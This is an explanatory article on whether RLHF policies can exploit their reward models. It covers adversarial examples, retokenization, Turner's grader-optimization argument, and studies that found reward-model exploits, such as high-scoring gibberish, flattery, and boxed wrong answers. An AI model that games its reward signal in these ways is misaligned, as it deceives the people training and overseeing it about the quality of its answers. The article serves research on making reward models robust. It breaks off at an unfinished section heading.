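# Language models whose generated text is the reward model's input

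## How does a reward model score text, and what limits an attacker in the physical world?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second neural network (the reward model) learns from the comparisons to score any answer, and further training makes the language model more likely to write answers that score well. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI researchers used this method to train InstructGPT. RLHF is now one of several stages in turning a raw text predictor into an assistant.

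The language model writes the text that the reward model scores. Some writers on AI safety therefore compare it to an attacker who can feed a classifier any input, which a robot in front of a camera cannot do. The comparison draws on both RLHF and the study of attacks on classifiers.

### From text to score

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. It writes by sampling one, appending it and repeating. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the ones before it. The model therefore defines a probability distribution π(y | x) over all possible responses y to a prompt x. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule by which an agent picks its actions. This distribution is the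 language model's policy, and the model being trained is also called the policy. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, called the reference model, to measure how much the policy has changed.

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 different ten-token responses. Nearly all of them are gibberish that the policy would almost never write.

*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a reward model as a function that maps a prompt and a response, both token sequences, to a single number, r(x, y). Developers usually build one by taking a language model and adding a small layer that converts the model's internal representation at the last token into a score, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The resulting network returns a score for any string of tokens, including gibberish.

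The human annotators do not supply these numbers themselves. Scores that people assign directly are inconsistent, and for that reason, *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, annotators see two responses and say which is better. A formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, links their choices to scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

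If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first response is 50%. A lead of one point makes it 73%, and a lead of three points 95%. Training adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers inside it) to make the choices people made as probable as possible. For each comparison, it reduces −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where y_c is the chosen response and y_r the rejected one. This quantity is about 0.05 when the chosen response leads by three points and about 3.05 when it trails by three, so the comparisons the network gets badly wrong affect its parameters most.

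The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would change no prediction, and a score of 4 is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt. The comparisons also cover only a small fraction of possible texts. According to Lambert, those for InstructGPT covered about 33,000 prompts. The data constrain the scores of texts similar to the ones people compared, but the scores of very different texts depend on how the network extrapolates.

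### One step of training

In each cycle of the reinforcement learning stage, the policy samples several responses to a prompt from a dataset, and the reward model scores each one. The training program then compares each score with the average for that prompt and changes the policy's parameters to make responses above the average more probable and those below it less probable.

Suppose four responses score 1.0, 0.4, 0.2 and −0.4. The average is 0.3, so the four differences, which the field calls advantages, are 0.7, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.7. In one simple version among those that Lambert presents, the update is proportional to the average of

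(rᵢ − mean score) × ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

over the sampled responses. The second factor is the direction in parameter space that makes response yᵢ more probable, and the first sets how far to go and whether to go forward or back. The first response gets a strong push up, the last an equally strong push down, and the middle two barely move. InstructGPT's algorithm, proximal policy optimization, estimates the advantage with a further network and caps the size of each change, but the principle is the same. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the reference model, although many recent setups for training models to reason leave it out.

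Lambert distinguishes standard RLHF from ordinary reinforcement learning. His textbook example of ordinary reinforcement learning is a thermostat that earns a reward whenever the room is within two degrees of a target. The thermostat can switch the heater on or off, but how fast the room then warms depends on physics outside its control, and the reward depends on the room. In standard RLHF, the prompt and response make up the whole episode, and the reward model scores them directly instead of scoring a new state of the world that the response brought about.

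### Adversarial examples

Any trained classifier will fail on inputs unlike those it learned from. A brief from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier shown a fish. An adversarial example is more troubling because the input can look ordinary and someone has searched for one that makes the classifier fail.

Take a photograph of a turtle that an image classifier labels correctly. An attacker with access to the classifier's internals wants it to answer "rifle". Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, write the standard attack as an optimization problem:

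maximize log P(rifle | x′) over all images x′ that differ from the photograph x by less than ε

Here ε is a small number that keeps the altered picture close to the original. The attacker computes whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would raise the probability of "rifle", then moves all the pixels a little in the direction that raises it, and repeats. Often a person sees no change.

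This attacker, known in the field as an input-space attacker, sets every pixel, and the altered file goes directly into the classifier.

### The same attack with a real object

An attacker who can alter only the turtle, with paint or stickers, has a harder job, because the classifier receives a camera image that also depends on light, distance and angle. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes the obstacles when the object is a road sign and the camera is on a moving car. Distance, angle, light and weather change continuously. The standard attack spreads its changes over the whole picture, but an attacker cannot alter the background behind a sign, which also shifts as the car moves. Changes too faint for the camera to pick up are lost, and printers do not reproduce colors exactly.

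Attacks that ignore these obstacles often fail outdoors. Athalye and colleagues accounted for them by searching for a surface pattern that fools the classifier on average over a range of simulated distances, rotations, lighting conditions and printing errors. They then 3D-printed a turtle with the resulting pattern and took 100 photographs of it from many sides. The classifier labeled it a rifle in 82 of them and a turtle in two. For a baseball with a pattern designed to produce the label "espresso", it gave that label in 59 of 100 photographs. Eykholt and colleagues used a similar method to design black and white stickers for a stop sign. A classifier they had built labeled the stickered sign a 45 mph speed limit sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames from a passing car.

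Both experiments date from 2017 and used classifiers that are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about vision systems in use today. The experiments do show that physical obstacles make an attack harder without ruling it out. Athalye and colleagues also found that an object's surface generally has to change more visibly for the attack to work across a wider range of viewpoints and lighting.

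### Why the physical maximum is never higher

The two situations can be put side by side. Let r be the score that the attacker wants to raise, whether that is a classifier's probability for "rifle" or a reward model's verdict. Let Z be the set of all inputs that the scoring network accepts. The input-space attacker solves

max r(z) over all z in Z

A physical agent cannot pick z. It acts, its actions leave the world in some state s, and a sensor o turns that state into an input, o(s). If S is the set of states that the agent's actions can bring about, the agent solves

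max r(o(s)) over all s in S

Every o(s) is a member of Z, so the physical agent searches a subset of the inputs that the other attacker searches in full. Its maximum score therefore cannot exceed the other attacker's, and the two are equal only if some attainable state produces an input that scores as high as the best in Z.

If the camera position and lighting can vary, the agent has to maximize the average of r(o(s)) over all the conditions that might occur. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so the inequality still holds. But equality is even harder to reach, because the object would have to get the maximum score from the classifier in almost every photograph.

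This reasoning doesn't determine how large the gap is. It is large when no real scene can produce the highest-scoring inputs, such as a precise pattern of faint differences between neighboring pixels, which lens blur and camera noise wipe out. Athalye and colleagues mention the extreme case of a sensor that replaces each pixel with a random value, against which no adversarial object could work. If an agent could instead unplug the camera and send its own signal down the cable, it could produce any z, and the gap would close. "Physical realizability" is the requirement that an input correspond to some attainable state of the world, seen through the evaluator's sensors. How much it protects depends on the agent's powers and on the sensor.

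It also doesn't stop a physical agent from earning reward without doing its task. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) recounts an experiment in which people used flat renderings of a three-dimensional scene to judge a robot hand's attempts to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which on screen looked the same as progress towards a grasp. It had found an attainable state s with a high r(o(s)) without completing the task.

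### Features and working objects

Malware detection has the same divide, which *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) formalizes. A detector first converts a program into a list of numbers, called features, and then classifies the list. For DREBIN, a detector of malicious Android apps, each feature is a yes-or-no entry, such as whether the app requests a certain permission or contains a certain web address. An attack in "feature space" finds changes to the list that would make the detector classify the app as harmless. An attack in "problem space" has to produce an actual app, and there is no general method for turning an altered list back into a program.

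Pierazzi and colleagues list four requirements for a problem-space attack. The attacker must be able to make the change. The changed object must keep its function, which for malware means that it still does its damage. It must look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the change must survive routine clean-up such as the removal of dead code. Meeting these requirements tends to alter features the attacker didn't intend to change. These are called "side-effect features" in the paper, and they may raise or lower the detector's score. For example, inserting one harmless-looking function also adds the code it depends on.

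From this the paper derives the malware version of the inequality above, that an attack using a real object can at best equal the strongest attack in feature space. It also proves that a problem-space attack must exist if a feature-space attack exists and the attacker knows how to set every feature to any permitted value. The paper's example is digital images whose pixels the attacker can change one by one.

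Its own experiment shows that the obstacle may offer little protection in practice. Using a collection of about 170,000 Android apps, the team transplanted code from harmless apps into malicious ones, behind conditions that never come true, so that the new code never runs. Excluding apps on which the transplanting software crashed, every piece of malware got past both DREBIN and a hardened version of it, typically after a few minutes of computation. An attacker only has to cross the detector's threshold, so lowering the maximum the attacker can reach doesn't help if that maximum is still beyond the threshold. The RLHF update has no threshold. It reinforces any response that beats the average for its prompt, however high that average already is, so the attainable maximum matters more there.

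Pierazzi and colleagues list attacks on text among those without side-effect features. This doesn't prove that the attacker is completely free, since they classify eyeglass frames made to fool face recognition the same way, and those frames must be printed and work on a turning head. They report no such physical constraint for text, which the attacker only has to type. The limits they do give, that a sentence should keep its meaning and look natural to a reader, come from the attacker's wish to get the text past people.

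## What is the argument, and is the policy's text exactly what the reward model reads?

A language model in training is in much the same position as someone typing text to fool a classifier, since nothing physical stands between its words and the reward model. The argument that starts from this fact has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The response that the policy writes is the input that the reward model scores.
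2. The policy can write any string of tokens.
3. Some of those strings are exploits, meaning responses that the reward model scores highly although the people it stands in for would not approve them.
4. Training makes high-scoring responses more probable, so it works as a search for high scores.
5. Therefore nothing physical keeps training from the exploits.

The conclusion is weaker than it sounds. People who say that there is "no barrier" between a language model and its reward model's errors may have any of three questions in mind:

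- Can the policy write the exploit? This depends on the software between the policy and the reward model, and on the rules for sampling tokens.
- Will training find it? This depends on how often the policy writes something close to the exploit, and on whether the near misses also score well.
- Does it still pay after penalties and corrections? Developers may charge the policy for moving away from the reference model, or retrain the reward model on the exploits they catch.

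If the answer to any of these questions is no, the finished model won't use the exploit. The argument shows at most that text lacks the protection of physical realizability. A given exploit could still be so improbable that it never appears in training, or the penalties for using it could exceed the reward it brings.

### From sampled tokens to a score

The policy's output is a list of numbers, each of them the position of a token in the vocabulary. The reward model's input is also a list of numbers, but often not the same one. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, write out the steps in between. (Their attack scrambles the policy's tokens first, which ordinary training does not do.)

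1. A program decodes the sampled numbers, looking up the characters for each one and joining them into text.
2. It puts this text, together with the user's prompt, into the reward model's chat template, a fixed pattern of markers for where each speaker's turn begins and ends.
3. The reward model's tokenizer splits the result into tokens again.
4. The reward model computes a score from these tokens.

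Write a for the sampled tokens, x for the prompt, D for decoding, C for the template and E for the final tokenization. The reward model then scores

z = E(C(x, D(a)))

This chain of functions plays the role that the sensor o plays for a physical agent. The policy can choose a but not z, so the earlier inequality also applies to the policy. The important quantity is the number of useful inputs that the chain rules out.

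verl is an open-source library for training language models with reinforcement learning. According to its *Config Explanation*, if the reward model's template differs from the policy's, the program has to decode each response and apply the reward model's template. If the templates are identical, a developer can switch off this conversion and pass the policy's sampled token IDs directly to the reward model.

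An LLM judge, a language model instructed to grade responses, instead receives the response as text inside a longer message, the rest of which the developer wrote. For example, the sample code in verl's *Reward Loop* sends a remote model a message asking it to check the question and the response, then takes the last line of the reply as the score.

### Token sequences that never arrive

Most language models use tokenizers that build long tokens by merging short ones, and the short ones stay in the vocabulary. Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, give the example of Qwen2.5, a family of open models whose vocabulary contains "The" as well as "T" and "he". The policy can sample either "The" or "T" followed by "he". Both decode to the same word, but the tokenizer always encodes that word as the single token.

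Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* explains that decoding tokens into text and encoding that text again can produce a different token sequence from the original. Engineers call this retokenization drift. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* (2025) describes it as a mismatch between the tokens a model generated and the tokens its trainer later uses, even though the text is identical.

A reward model behind such a conversion therefore never receives "T" followed by "he". If that split happened to raise its score, an attacker with direct access to the reward model's token input could exploit it, but the policy could not. The conversion keeps only one of the many ways to split a long text into tokens, but it always preserves the text itself, so the policy can still use exploits that depend on the characters.

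Dong and Qin also measured how often the conversion changes a response's tokens. They sampled almost 25,000 responses to addition and school mathematics problems from four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, then decoded and re-encoded each one. The smallest model had the highest share of changed responses, 5.2%, on mathematics problems in chat format. Outside that model's mathematics runs, the share was at most 0.39% in every setting. An affected response differed in 2.6 tokens on average, and changed tokens made up at most 0.08% of the total in any setting. Usually, the tokenizer had merged pieces that the model had written separately.

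These were ordinary answers to ordinary problems. The rates could be higher for exploits, since strange text probably contains more strange splits. But Zhang and colleagues ran their attack through this same conversion, and the attack still found gibberish that a leading reward model scored above answers from GPT-5.

Re-tokenization can also interfere with learning. A trainer that receives only text will reinforce the token "The" even when the policy sampled "T" and "he". Dong and Qin tested how much this could matter by deliberately splitting tokens. In a small model learning three-digit addition, splitting about one token in 25 moved the training update about 0.56 times as far as replacing the whole batch of responses. They then trained 18 pairs of models on a fixed set of answers to mathematics problems, splitting a tenth of the tokens for one model in each pair. The model trained on the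 original tokens was more accurate in 14 pairs, but the average gap was only 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8. Re-tokenization by itself changes only 0.08% of tokens, far fewer than either experiment changed, so it's unlikely to determine whether a model learns an exploit.

The text itself can also change when a model works over many turns and calls tools. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), which describes a training system for such agents, lists changed whitespace, changed delimiters and repaired syntax among the possible differences between what the model wrote and what a later prompt contains. Dong and Qin constructed nine cases in which software parsed a tool call and wrote it out again, and the text changed in all nine. A reward model given the rebuilt conversation would score a slightly edited version of the policy's text.

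### Parts of the input outside the policy's control

Vocabularies contain special tokens, which mark things like the end of a response or the start of the user's turn. The policy can sample them like any other token. Many decoding programs drop them, so an exploit made of special tokens would disappear before scoring. Re-encoding can also introduce special tokens. If a policy spells out a special token's name in ordinary characters, some tokenizers encode those characters as the real marker. Dong and Qin excluded such responses from their count because the difference is more than a new way of splitting the same text. A filter that checks only the policy's sampled token IDs would miss them.

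The policy can add to the prompt but can't change it; in verl, the prompt comes from a file of training data. An input-space attacker could search for a favorable prompt as well as a favorable response, but the policy must produce a response that scores well after the prompt it is given. This favors exploits that work on almost any prompt, because training will reinforce them far more often than exploits that work only on a narrow topic, such as Portuguese grammar.

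Responses also have a maximum length. The example settings in verl's documentation allow 512 tokens, and Zhang and colleagues allowed 2,048. The cap rules out any exploit that needs more tokens. It can also cut a response off partway through its last character, because some characters, such as emoji, can take several tokens.

Models trained to reason write out their working before they answer. A developer can delete the working and have the reward model score only the final answer. *T1* (2026), a paper on training agents that work in a computer terminal, reports that templates do something similar in long conversations by removing the reasoning that came before the latest user message. Deleted text can't mislead the reward model directly, but it can still affect the score because the policy may use it to work out what to put in the answer.

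These restrictions limit where and how much the policy can write, but they put few limits on what it writes. A policy that can produce any ordinary text can still put flattery, false citations or a page of repeated punctuation in its answer, all of which reach the reward model unchanged.

### Which strings can the policy write?

The formula for a language model's next-token probabilities never gives exactly zero, except through rounding. In this sense, the policy can write any string up to the length limit.

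Developers can change the probabilities of the policy's responses with sampling rules. "Top-k" sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step. "Top-p" sampling keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p and discards the rest. Temperature makes the distribution flatter or more peaked without removing any tokens. If p is 95%, a string that contains a token discarded at that step has zero probability, and it stays at zero unless training on other responses brings the token back into the group.

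verl's default settings for training have no such cut-off. Temperature is 1, top-p is 1 and top-k is off, so the program samples from the full distribution. The claim that the policy can write any string is therefore close to true for a training run with these defaults, and false for one that discards unlikely tokens.

The space of strings is enormous. A vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, roughly the size of Llama 3's, allows

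128,000²⁰ ≈ 10^102

sequences of 20 tokens. For 2,048 tokens the figure is about 10^10,460. Somewhat fewer distinct texts exist, because different sequences can decode to the same one, but this hardly matters at such a scale. With most of this space far from anything the annotators compared, it would be surprising if no text in it received a score far too high.

The same figures make it less likely that training will find any particular exploit. Zhang and colleagues used 64 prompts per update and eight responses per prompt, or 512 responses, so a thousand updates would sample about half a million. Suppose an exploit consists of 20 particular tokens, and the policy gives each a probability of one in a thousand after the ones before it. The whole string then has a probability of 10^−60. No training run will sample it by chance, and the update rule can directly reinforce only sampled responses.

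Training searches such a space in small steps. For example, a reward model might add half a point for each compliment to the user. If the policy already compliments the user in one response out of fifty, those responses score slightly above the others for the same prompt, so the update makes compliments more common. Soon some responses contain two compliments and score higher again. Each step toward a response full of compliments is something the policy already writes occasionally, and it scores higher than the step before. A string of gibberish that scores well only when all 20 tokens are in place has no such intermediate steps, so training will almost certainly miss it even though the policy can write it.

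The comparison with an input-space attacker is also weakest here. That attacker finds the highest-scoring input in all of Z. Training starts from what the model already tends to write, so it can end up with text very different from the attacker's.

### Ability and incentive

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, separates an AI system's ability to exploit another system from its reasons for doing so. It starts from the observation that most plans for making AI safe use one machine learning system to train or check another. It calls the system being trained the main system and the other the helper. In RLHF, the policy is the main system and the reward model is the helper. The essay then rates five kinds of plan, and describes the ratings as subjective.

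| Plan | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge difficult work | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation followed by amplification, in which a model consults copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
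| Auditing tools that only check the finished system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

RLHF gives the policy a strong incentive to exploit the reward model, because that model supplies the training signal, which makes exploiting it part of the objective. Imitation learning has no comparable score to inflate. The closest equivalent is overfitting the examples, which FAR.AI considers fairly harmless.

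FAR.AI gives general criteria for rating ability but doesn't explain the rating in each row, including this "Medium". One criterion is how much computing power the main system can use to develop an exploit, from a single pass through its own network up to a large cluster. The other is how much the main system knows about the helper. It may have only a rough idea of how the helper works, be able to submit inputs and see the results, or have the helper's full code and parameters.

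By these criteria, RLHF belongs in the middle. The training process allows trial and error, because it submits many responses to the reward model and gets a score for each. An auditing tool applied once at the end doesn't allow this, and FAR.AI rates ability there as "Low". But the policy normally can't inspect the reward model's parameters. In the amplification plan, where the rating is "High", the helper is a copy of the model, so the model may know the helper's weaknesses.

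FAR.AI was rating how well equipped the main system is to discover an exploit. Neither criterion concerns the freedom to write arbitrary text, so a "Medium" rating is compatible with the claim that the policy can write any exploit.

The essay also defends the premise that exploits exist. It proposes, as a best guess, that a moderately resourced attacker can exploit every current machine learning system that solves a non-trivial task. One of its main examples is the Go program KataGo. FAR.AI's researchers and their colleagues trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it beat a superhuman version of the program in 97% of games. The case is useful here because the opponent had to reach every position through legal moves, with KataGo moving in between, which is a much tighter restriction than any that a language model faces when it writes a response.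 The result is only indirect evidence about reward models, though, because the rules of Go determine the winner and KataGo was an opponent, not a source of reward.

### Who is the attacker?

The word "attacker" suggests someone who wants to fool the reward model, and it isn't obvious that anyone in RLHF does. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, has argued that it matters a great deal whether anyone does. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* discusses an AI system that is meant to make diamonds. Suppose its only goal is to produce plans that a very clever person would rate as yielding many diamonds. Turner says the goal of such a system is high ratings, not diamonds, so it would look for plans that trick the person into an absurdly high rating. A better grader would make those plans harder to find, but the system would still be looking for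 them.

Turner calls this grader optimization, and he contrasts it with a system that wants diamonds. That system also compares plans and picks the one that seems best, but it has no reason to look for plans that would fool its own judgment, because being fooled would leave it with fewer diamonds. He does not object to using a grader during training, since a grader can help shape a system's goals without becoming the goal, much as a child whose parents praised hard work may grow up to value the work and not the praise.

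Turner's argument rests partly on a statistical effect called the optimizer's curse. Anyone who rates several options and takes the highest-rated one tends to pick an option whose rating is too high. Suppose the options are equally good and the errors in their ratings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point. The highest-rated option is then overrated on average by 0.85 points if there are three options, 3.2 if there are a thousand, and 4.9 if there are a million. Turner argues that this matters little for a person considering three plans for the afternoon, but that a machine searching every possible plan for the highest rating will choose one of the plans the grader overrates most.

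Turner's critics replied that trying to give a system the right goals directly moves the problem to how the system acquires those goals. If the people training it reward it for pictures of diamonds that they mistake for real ones, it may come to want pictures, and it will then pursue them with all its ability without ever attacking a grader. Turner answered that a system with imperfect values can still produce good results, whereas one bad error in the grader is enough to misdirect a system that searches for the highest rating. The critics accepted that small flaws in a system's values may be harmless, but they didn't consider wanting the wrong thing a small flaw. They added that a grader can be imperfect too, provided its remaining errors are too hard for the system to find.

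Another critic pointed out that people consider only a handful of plans at a time and still join cults and fall for bad ideologies, including some they invented themselves. Turner agreed that this made dangerous ideas look more common than he had assumed, but maintained that deliberately searching for them is much worse.

For RLHF, the strongest reply is the one about mistaken rewards. If the reward model overrates confident answers, the policy will become more confident whether or not it represents the reward model, so it can learn an exploit in training without aiming at the score. Turner's distinction still matters for what the model does after training. A model that only picked up a confident style might keep the style and go no further, while one that aims at the score would look for new ways to raise it.

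FAR.AI similarly says that in practice the adversary may be "a relatively stupid optimization process like SGD". SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, adjusts a network's parameters in many small steps, without planning or using a model of how the reward model works. Another commentator in the debate over Turner's essays described basic reinforcement learning as an unbounded search for the grader's errors that might be safe because it is so slow. This fits the arithmetic above, since the search has no fixed boundary but moves outward from what the policy already writes at a rate of a few hundred responses per update.

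A policy that had learned how reward models tend to fail would be a more dangerous attacker than SGD alone. FAR.AI notes that human researchers have carried out many successful attacks on systems whose internals they couldn't see, without practicing on them first. A language model that could do the same could find the 20-token string by reasoning instead of by chance during sampling. The string might then appear in the next batch of responses, even if its probability had previously been 10^−60, and the ordinary update rule would reinforce it like any other high-scoring response.

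## Do reward models give high scores to text no person would approve?

FAR.AI's Go example is only indirect evidence that reward models have exploits. Researchers get more direct evidence by searching for text that a reward model scores far too highly. They can use any search method, however artificial, because they only need to show that such text exists, not that normal training would produce it.

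The gibberish study by Zhang and colleagues has the most extreme results. It mainly targeted Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model that ranked first on RewardBench2, a standard test of reward models.

### Training a model to write gibberish

The attack uses a second language model, the attack model, and repeats four steps:

1. The attack model receives a user's prompt and writes eight responses of up to 2,048 tokens each.
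2. A fixed mapping replaces every token in each response with another token.
3. A program decodes the scrambled tokens into text, and the reward model scores the text as a response to the prompt.
4. The program computes each response's advantage, its lead over the average score, and divides it by the standard deviation of the eight scores. It then uses the results to update the attack model on its original, unscrambled responses.

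The attacker needs only the scores, not the reward model's parameters. Dividing by the standard deviation helps early on, when all eight responses score badly, because even a small difference between their scores then produces a full-sized update.

Zhang and colleagues tried two mappings. The first, identity mapping, keeps each token's number but looks it up in another model's vocabulary. The attack model was Qwen3-8B, which numbers its tokens differently from the Llama reward model, so the number for "house" in one vocabulary might be the number for a closing bracket in the other. The second, random permutation, shuffles the vocabulary once at the start, leaving special tokens in place, so each ordinary token always gets the same replacement.

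The first version of the paper, titled *Beyond Semantic Manipulation*, described sending token numbers directly into the reward model. The current version describes decoding them into text first, which makes the result more relevant to ordinary training, since anyone could type the high-scoring text.

Training used 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. It ran for about 1,500 updates with 512 responses each, or roughly 770,000 scored responses. Zhang and colleagues then tested the attack on 100 new prompts, with eight responses to each, and compared the scores with those of GPT-5's answers and of 2,048 random tokens. They repeated the experiment on a related reward model built on Qwen3-8B, which ranked sixth on RewardBench2.

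| Text | Llama reward model, mean score | Responses scoring above GPT-5's | Qwen reward model, mean score | Responses scoring above GPT-5's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Attack with identity mapping | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Attack with random permutation | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

The strongest attack scores 26.3 points above GPT-5's average. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap that large between two responses implies about a four-in-a-trillion chance that a person would prefer GPT-5's answer.

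One test prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The attack on the Qwen reward model produced fragments of code and several languages, repeating the German word for "now", the Chinese word for "tasty" and the string "LoginPage". This text scored 15.56, while GPT-5's story scored 14.38.

Before training, the attack model's scrambled text got an average score of −18.15 from the Llama reward model, well below random tokens. With identity mapping, the average rose slowly for about 500 updates and then steeply.

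Zhang and colleagues also cut the finished identity-mapping responses short and scored what was left. The Llama reward model gave the first 1,792 tokens about 7 points and all 2,048 tokens more than 30. The last eighth of the response accounted for most of the score, even though the text was highly repetitive. One possible reason is that training scored only whole responses, so the attack model was never rewarded for making the first 1,792 tokens score well by themselves.

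This complicates the earlier claim that training will miss an exploit with no rewarding intermediate steps. Training needs a path of small changes between complete responses, each scoring slightly higher than the last. Such a path may exist even if unfinished pieces of the final response score badly.

### What the scrambling changes

The attack's success rates say little about ordinary RLHF. Write Φ for the random permutation and π for the attack model's distribution before training. If we ignore the small changes from re-tokenization, the chance that the attack produces a text z is

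π(Φ⁻¹(z) | x)

where Φ⁻¹(z) is the text that the attack model has to write for the mapping to turn it into z. An ordinary policy produces the same text with probability π(z | x). When z is gibberish, π(z | x) is minute, but Φ⁻¹(z) may be something the attack model writes quite readily. If it often writes "the", for example, the scrambled text will contain some odd fragment just as often.

The permutation therefore leaves the set of possible texts almost unchanged but gives gibberish the probabilities that normally belong to readable text. The attack starts its search among gibberish, while an ordinary policy starts among sensible answers and would have to pass through much text that may score worse before reaching gibberish. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how often an ordinary policy would reach it.

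The study strongly supports the premise that exploits exist. Each mapping starts the search in a different part of the space of nonsense text, and the attack succeeded with both mappings on both reward models. If high-scoring gibberish were rare, it is unlikely that all four searches would have started near some. The main reservation is that both reward models come from the same developer and product family, so they may share weaknesses that other reward models lack.

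### Scoring every one-token answer

A computer can try every very short response, so no clever search is needed. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Google's open Gemma 2 models have the largest vocabulary, with about 256,000 tokens, twice as many as Llama 3's.

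The best-scoring tokens were mostly good answers. A two-billion-parameter reward model based on Gemma 2 gave its highest scores, around 4.5, to words such as "LOVE" and "felicity". Those scores were about seven standard deviations above the model's average of −5.3 over the tokens (standard deviation 1.4). All ten models' scores were skewed this way to some degree, with most tokens scoring low and a few scoring much higher.

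Many of the errors were scores that were too low. A three-billion-parameter model from the same developer scored "homosexuals" among its lowest tokens, along with fragments of code. Christian and colleagues suggest that words for minority groups appear disproportionately in the unsafe or rejected responses in the training data. Such errors can do harm by making a policy less likely to use a word, but they are not exploits, because an exploit requires a score that is too high.

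Such errors also appeared when the possible answers included phrases. Christian and colleagues took more than 7,000 people, things and concepts from a website where visitors choose between pairs of them, and used the ten reward models to score each as an answer to which was the greatest ever. Five models gave the highest score to "Unconditional love", one to "Sports bra" and another to the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The website's visitors had ranked "Universe" first, but the models ranked it 320th on average. Some disagreement is to be expected, because the visitors weren't a representative sample and saw pictures with the items, but "Sports bra" is hard to defend as an answer.

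For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used Greedy Coordinate Gradient. It starts with a string of fixed length, such as a row of x's, and uses the reward model's gradient to find token swaps that are likely to raise the score. It then tries some of them and repeats the process. They ran it only on the two-billion-parameter model.

A search over three-token answers found "LIFE." with two asterisks in front of it, which scored 9.4 on the one-word question. That is almost five points above the best single words, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people would prefer it more than 99% of the time. Few people are likely to prefer an answer so strongly because of asterisks and a full stop. When the question no longer required a one-word answer, a longer search produced a string containing "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" that scored 9.7.

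This text is much closer to English than Zhang and colleagues' gibberish, but a language model would still rarely write it. Christian and colleagues note that many of the strings they found are ungrammatical, which probably makes them unlike a trained language model's output. They leave open how the reward models' quirks would interact with the KL penalty, the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model.

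### Rewording that should not change the ranking

Reward models also make errors on text that looks almost ordinary. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) started with pairs of responses from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench2, in which one response is known to be better. They altered the prompts or responses in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. Some changes added spaces around punctuation or introduced typing errors, and others paraphrased the whole text. They counted how often reward models still scored the better response higher.

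In RewardBench's mathematics problems, every correct solution put its final answer in a box, and every wrong solution put it under a heading that said "Answer". Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics. A reward model's ranking accuracy could then fall from over 95% to 73%, so at least some of the original accuracy came from the format. A policy trained against such a reward model might learn to put wrong answers in boxes.

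Other changes were more adversarial. In programming problems, the researchers added the comment "bad" to every line of the correct code and "good" to every line of the faulty code, which doesn't affect what either program does. Some changes pushed accuracy below 50%, which is worse than chance. Of the seven reward models that output a score directly, the one that did best on the original test lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes.

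Wu and colleagues designed these changes by hand and didn't tune them to any reward model. They expect that an attack learned against a particular model would do more damage. A reversed ranking is weaker evidence than a high score for gibberish, though, because the reward model may have given both responses middling scores that differed only slightly. These errors may still matter more in ordinary training than high scores for gibberish do, because a policy already writes boxes, headings and comments.

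They also trained a reward model to be less sensitive to wording. For each response y with a human rating s, another language model wrote a paraphrase ỹ, and training minimized the average of

(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

The first term penalizes a wrong score and the second penalizes a difference between the two versions. The researchers set α, the weight of the second term, to 10. On RewardBench's ordinary conversations, the drop in accuracy caused by the alterations shrank from 15.3 percentage points to 7.9, but accuracy on the unaltered conversations fell from 93.6% to 90.5%. On reasoning problems the drop shrank less, from 20.7 points to 15.8. The method also helped with kinds of alteration absent from the model's training, but these were all alterations to sensible text, so it's unclear whether it would help against pure gibberish.

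A reward model can score reworded text consistently and still fail to detect bad reasoning. *Reward Under Attack* examines process reward models, which grade mathematical reasoning step by step. Rewording a correct solution hardly changed their grades, but they often failed to detect reasoning that the researchers had deliberately corrupted.

### Phrases that raise any score

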